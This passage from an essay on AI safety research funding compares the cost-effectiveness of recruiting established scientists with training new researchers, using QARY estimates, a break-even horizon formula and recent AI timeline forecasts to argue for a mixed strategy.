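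In absolute terms, though, the rise is tiny. It is equivalent to one attendee in 200 moving permanently from an irrelevant topic to one ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness. With 310 attendees, that is one or two people, assuming their roles are typical of the group. So the estimate of 29,000 QARYs per $1 million could be about right if the event changed two careers, and far too high if it changed none.

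A funder couldn't buy 29,000 QARYs with $1 million. The money would pay for about 190 socials at $5,200 each, but NeurIPS takes place only once a year. The figure describes a cheap event, and extra spending on it would soon bring in fewer new people per dollar.

Most of the inputs are guesses. The modelers asked people who had run such programs what participants worked on before and after, then adjusted the answers for consistency. *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* says they filled in most assumptions second-hand "following a short moment of thought". It calls this method a weak way to estimate relevance, and recommends comparing participants' research records before and after a program with those of similar people who didn't take part. The Atlas estimate is weaker still, because its organizers were too busy to discuss it.

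The results depend heavily on how relevant each research topic is assumed to be. For a hypothetical contest on how to keep AI systems from seeking power, the modelers made the topic ten times as relevant as hidden behavior, cut the prize money by $15,000 and got 9,900 QARYs per $1 million instead of 390. They acknowledge that switching between two plausible opinions about which topics matter could change the estimated impact of a student program a thousandfold. Disagreement about topics could therefore account for much of the roughly six-thousandfold gap between the best professional program and the worst student one, even if professionals and students were equally easy to recruit.

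The models also leave out how programs affect one another. A social event that brings two professors into AI safety might make a student program more useful by easing the shortage of supervisors, but the formula includes only the professors' own research.

### What happens after the funding ends

The analyses also estimate the value of paying researchers directly, which is closer to the choice between redirecting and training. In one case, $500,000 pays for a scientist to spend a year on hidden behavior in models instead of on something irrelevant to safety. In the other, $250,000 pays for a PhD student to make the same switch for five years.

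The modelers assumed that both people had ten times the average ability, and that the topic was ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness. A scientist with a weight of 1 would produce 1 × 10 × 10, or 100 QARYs, in the year. Discounting and slightly below-peak productivity reduce this to 84. The student has a weight of 0.1, which gives 10 QARYs a year before any adjustment. Students are less productive than they will be later, and much of their work is several years away, so the total for five years is only 8.7. That makes 170 QARYs per $1 million for the scientist and 35 for the student.

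A reader of *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* asked where the tenfold ability came from, since the settings in the code all appeared to be 1. Removing it would cut the scientist's result to about 17 and the student's to about 3.5, so the scientist would still be well ahead. But both would then do worse than the university group, which now beats only the student.

A more important assumption is that the benefits end when the funding does. Under this assumption, the student stops working on safety as soon as five years of training are over, and the scientist stops after one year, although some professors who moved into safety have stayed much longer.

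We used the published weights and discount rate to estimate roughly what happens if people keep working until year ten. A new graduate with a weight of 0.67 would produce 67 QARYs a year before discounting. From year five to year ten, they would produce about 66 after discounting, bringing their total to 75. A scientist who kept working until year ten would add about 310 to the original 84.

| What happens after the funding ends | Scientist, QARYs per $1 million | PhD student, QARYs per $1 million |
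|---|---|---|
| Both stop (as published) | 170 | 35 |
| Only the student continues to year ten | 170 | 300 |
| Both continue to year ten | 790 | 300 |

How long people stay in safety work can therefore reverse the ranking. But a scientist would need only another eleven months of safety work after the first year to match a student who continued to year ten. If every student continued to year ten, scientists would still produce more on average as long as more than about one in five of them also did.

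These additions ignore later salaries, changes in productivity and people who drop out. The salaries could matter most. If the same funder had to pay $500,000 for every additional year, the scientist's result would fall from 790 to about 80, and the student's from 300 to about 27. The higher results hold only if somebody else pays the later salaries, such as a university that already employs the professor or a company that hires the graduate. The additions also assume that a scientist who changes subject is almost fully productive immediately, which the pivot penalty makes doubtful.

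The result still depends heavily on the discount rate. At 20 percent, the student would not catch up with a scientist who stayed, even over a whole career. With no discounting, the student would overtake after about 19 years, because a graduate costs half as much to fund as a scientist and has two-thirds of the weight.

### A break-even horizon

A simpler approach is to count every year of research equally until some cutoff, and nothing after it. Let *a* be the number of researchers a program gains per $1 million, weighted for the quality of their work and leaving out those who would have joined anyway. Let *l* be the delay in years before they do useful work. By year *T*, they have contributed *a* × (*T* − *l*) researcher-years. If *s* stands for established researchers and *n* for new ones, the two routes tie when

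*a*ₛ(*T* − *l*ₛ) = *a*ₙ(*T* − *l*ₙ)

which gives

*T* = (*a*ₙ*l*ₙ − *a*ₛ*l*ₛ) / (*a*ₙ − *a*ₛ)

This holds only if *a*ₙ is greater than *a*ₛ. If $1 million gains at least as many established researchers as new ones, after weighting for quality, and the established researchers start sooner, the new ones never catch up.

Suppose $1 million can bring in either two established researchers, who need six months to become useful, or a group of new researchers, who need three years but then do as much work as four established ones. By the time the new researchers become useful, the established pair has done five researcher-years of work. The new researchers then gain on them by two researcher-years every year, so they catch up after another 2.5 years, and *T* is 5.5 years. If the cutoff comes sooner, the money is better spent on established researchers.

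These values are only illustrative, and changing one at a time moves the answer a good deal:

| Change to the example | Break-even horizon |
|---|---|
| None (*a*ₛ = 2, *l*ₛ = 0.5, *a*ₙ = 4, *l*ₙ = 3) | 5.5 years |
| Half as many established researchers (*a*ₛ = 1) | 3.8 years |
| New researchers worth three instead of four (*a*ₙ = 3) | 8 years |
| New researchers useful after one year (*l*ₙ = 1) | 1.5 years |
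| New researchers useful after five years (*l*ₙ = 5) | 9.5 years |

The last two rows may explain some of the disagreement among organizers. Those who have seen students do good work within a year assume a much shorter delay than those who think of training as a doctorate, so the two groups would reach opposite conclusions about a cutoff five years away even if they agreed on everything else.

Nobody has measured *a* for either route. Low response rates to outreach and the pivot penalty reduce *a*ₛ, and a shortage of supervisors reduces *a*ₙ. Combining Arkose's costs with invented success rates gave a range of about one to 20 established researchers per $1 million, before weighting for quality. In the example, four per $1 million would be enough to keep established researchers ahead forever. The formula also leaves out the possibility that trainees will later train others, which would make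 the break-even point earlier if it happened soon enough.

### How much time forecasters expect

In the past few months, forecasters have come to expect much faster AI progress. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by Daniel Kokotajlo, gave median dates for the "Automated Coder" milestone, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

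In August the AI Futures Project explained a simple way to make this forecast, based on how much AI speeds up programming. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was already making programmers at the leading companies twice as fast, a gain of 1 times normal human speed. He expected this gain to double every five months, and put the Automated Coder at about 20 times human speed, a gain of 19. Growing from 1 to 19 takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, which gives a date of spring 2028. If each doubling took three and a half months instead, the date would be late 2027. The estimates of the current speedup come partly from surveys of Anthropic employees, who the forecasters think probably exaggerate it.

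Another member of the team, Brendan Halstead, gave a 60 percent chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and an 80 percent chance by January 2035. That leaves a 20 percent chance that it would take more than eight years.

On November 5, METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, published a report on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company and concluded that AI development there was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly with the help of AI. Outsiders can't check this conclusion because Anthropic withheld the most important evidence, which could have helped competitors. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gives METR's range as about 1.3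 to 3 times the earlier rate. A speedup at the low end of that range would be much less alarming.

Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. They define this roughly as the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, who expected faster progress than the rest of the group, had previously given it a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. The group wrote the update quickly and warned that the modeling might contain errors, but thought these were very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions.

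Mowshowitz also expects rapid progress, but he puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent (*Quickly, There's No Time*). Mother Jones reports that even most people who fear AI takeover think the extreme risks are more likely a few years away than a few months.

Other forecasters expect far more time. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median AI expert put artificial general intelligence at 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good forecasting record) put it at 2047. Both dates are conditional on its arrival before 2100. The survey took place in April and May, before the METR report, so the respondents might give earlier dates now.

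The table shows how many researcher-years $1 million would have bought by each of these dates, counting from mid-November 2026. It uses the illustrative values from the break-even example.

| Forecast | Milestone | Established researchers | New researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, end of 2027 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 1.2 | 0 |
| Kokotajlo in April, mid-2028 | Automated Coder | 2.2 | 0 |
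| Lifland in April, mid-2030 | Automated Coder | 6.2 | 2.4 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2050 | Artificial general intelligence | 46 | 82 |

The four dates depend on different definitions and assumptions. An Automated Coder only has to be better at programming than the engineers it replaces, while the Forecasting Research Institute asked about AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. A person could consistently expect the first in 2028 and the second in 2040. The AI Futures Project also assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down, so its dates would be too early if governments or companies did.

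The relevant cutoff for recruiting safety researchers is when human safety research stops mattering, and none of these milestones matches it exactly. A company might prefer AI researchers to human ones to improve capabilities, but still need people to judge whether it can trust the AI's safety work. In that case, human safety research would still matter after the Superhuman AI Researcher arrived. It could also stop mattering earlier, if a company made the crucial decisions before then. I would treat the forecasts as rough guides to the cutoff, with an error of at least a few years in either direction.

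If the most alarming forecast is right, neither route will produce much. A professor who joined the MATS Residency in early 2027 might still be in it at the end of the year. Funding would then be most useful for people already in the field or ready to start within weeks.

### Why uncertain timelines favor a mix

The choice of route depends on the chance of a late arrival as well as on the median forecast. A funder who compares only the median with the break-even horizon, then puts all the money into the route that comparison favours, can therefore choose the wrong one.

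Suppose the chance of reaching the cutoff, after which human research no longer matters, is the same every year. In the example, new researchers start two and a half years after established ones and do twice as much from then on. They therefore do more on average if research is more than 50 percent likely to still matter after that delay, which is true when the yearly chance of reaching the cutoff is below about 24 percent. At that rate the two routes tie, even though the median cutoff is only two and a half years away. If the cutoff date were known, it would have to be five and a half years away for the routes to tie.

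A research discount rate has the same effect in this calculation as a yearly chance of reaching the cutoff. At the 20 percent rate the Center for AI Safety usually uses, new researchers come out about 14 percent ahead of established ones. At 30 percent, which the modelers also thought plausible, they fall about 18 percent behind.

None of this shows that a funder should pay for both routes, because the case for a mix depends on diminishing returns. If each additional $1 million spent on a route gained the same number of researchers, and every researcher-year did the same amount of good, the best plan would be to spend everything on whichever route did more good per dollar.

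Each further professor will probably cost more to recruit, and good supervisors can take only so many trainees. A funder who has already recruited the professors who are easiest to recruit may therefore get more from the next $1 million by training students. If good supervisors have no room for more trainees, recruiting professors may be the better use of the money.

Research itself may also have diminishing returns. If the most useful experiments come first, a field that doubles its research won't necessarily double its progress. As an example, suppose that a funder has $10 million, that human research will stop mattering in either one year or ten, with equal chances, and that progress grows with the square root of researcher-years. Using the values from the break-even example again:

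| Split of the money | Researcher-years if one year remains | Researcher-years if ten years remain | Average researcher-years | Average progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on established researchers | 10 | 190 | 100 | 8.5 |
| Half on each | 5 | 235 | 120 | 8.8 |
| All on new researchers | 0 | 280 | 140 | 8.4 |

New researchers do the most work on average, but none if only one year remains. Of the options compared, the even split produces the most progress, although the best split would put about 30 percent into established researchers. The advantage is small and would be smaller for a real funder, because hundreds of people already work on safety and would continue whatever the funder did. I think the rising cost of recruiting is a stronger reason for a mix than the square root.

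Toby Ord argues that AI safety will probably be less neglected later, which is a reason to give extra weight to work done under short timelines. In the example, established researchers would match new ones on average only if each researcher-year in the short case were worth nine times as much as one in the long case, ignoring diminishing returns to research.

The forecasts also change faster than programs can. Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder moved by more than a year in one quarter, while a doctoral student who started because of an earlier forecast would still be in the first year. Mowshowitz argues that a plan is bad if it needs AI to take longer than 2027, or if it needs the crucial events to happen in 2027 and has no fallback. A mix of redirecting and training avoids both problems. The funder can also adjust the mix as evidence arrives, if it keeps some training places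 and some contact with professors every year. A program that has closed can't quickly rebuild its mentors, reputation or applicants if AI turns out to take longer.
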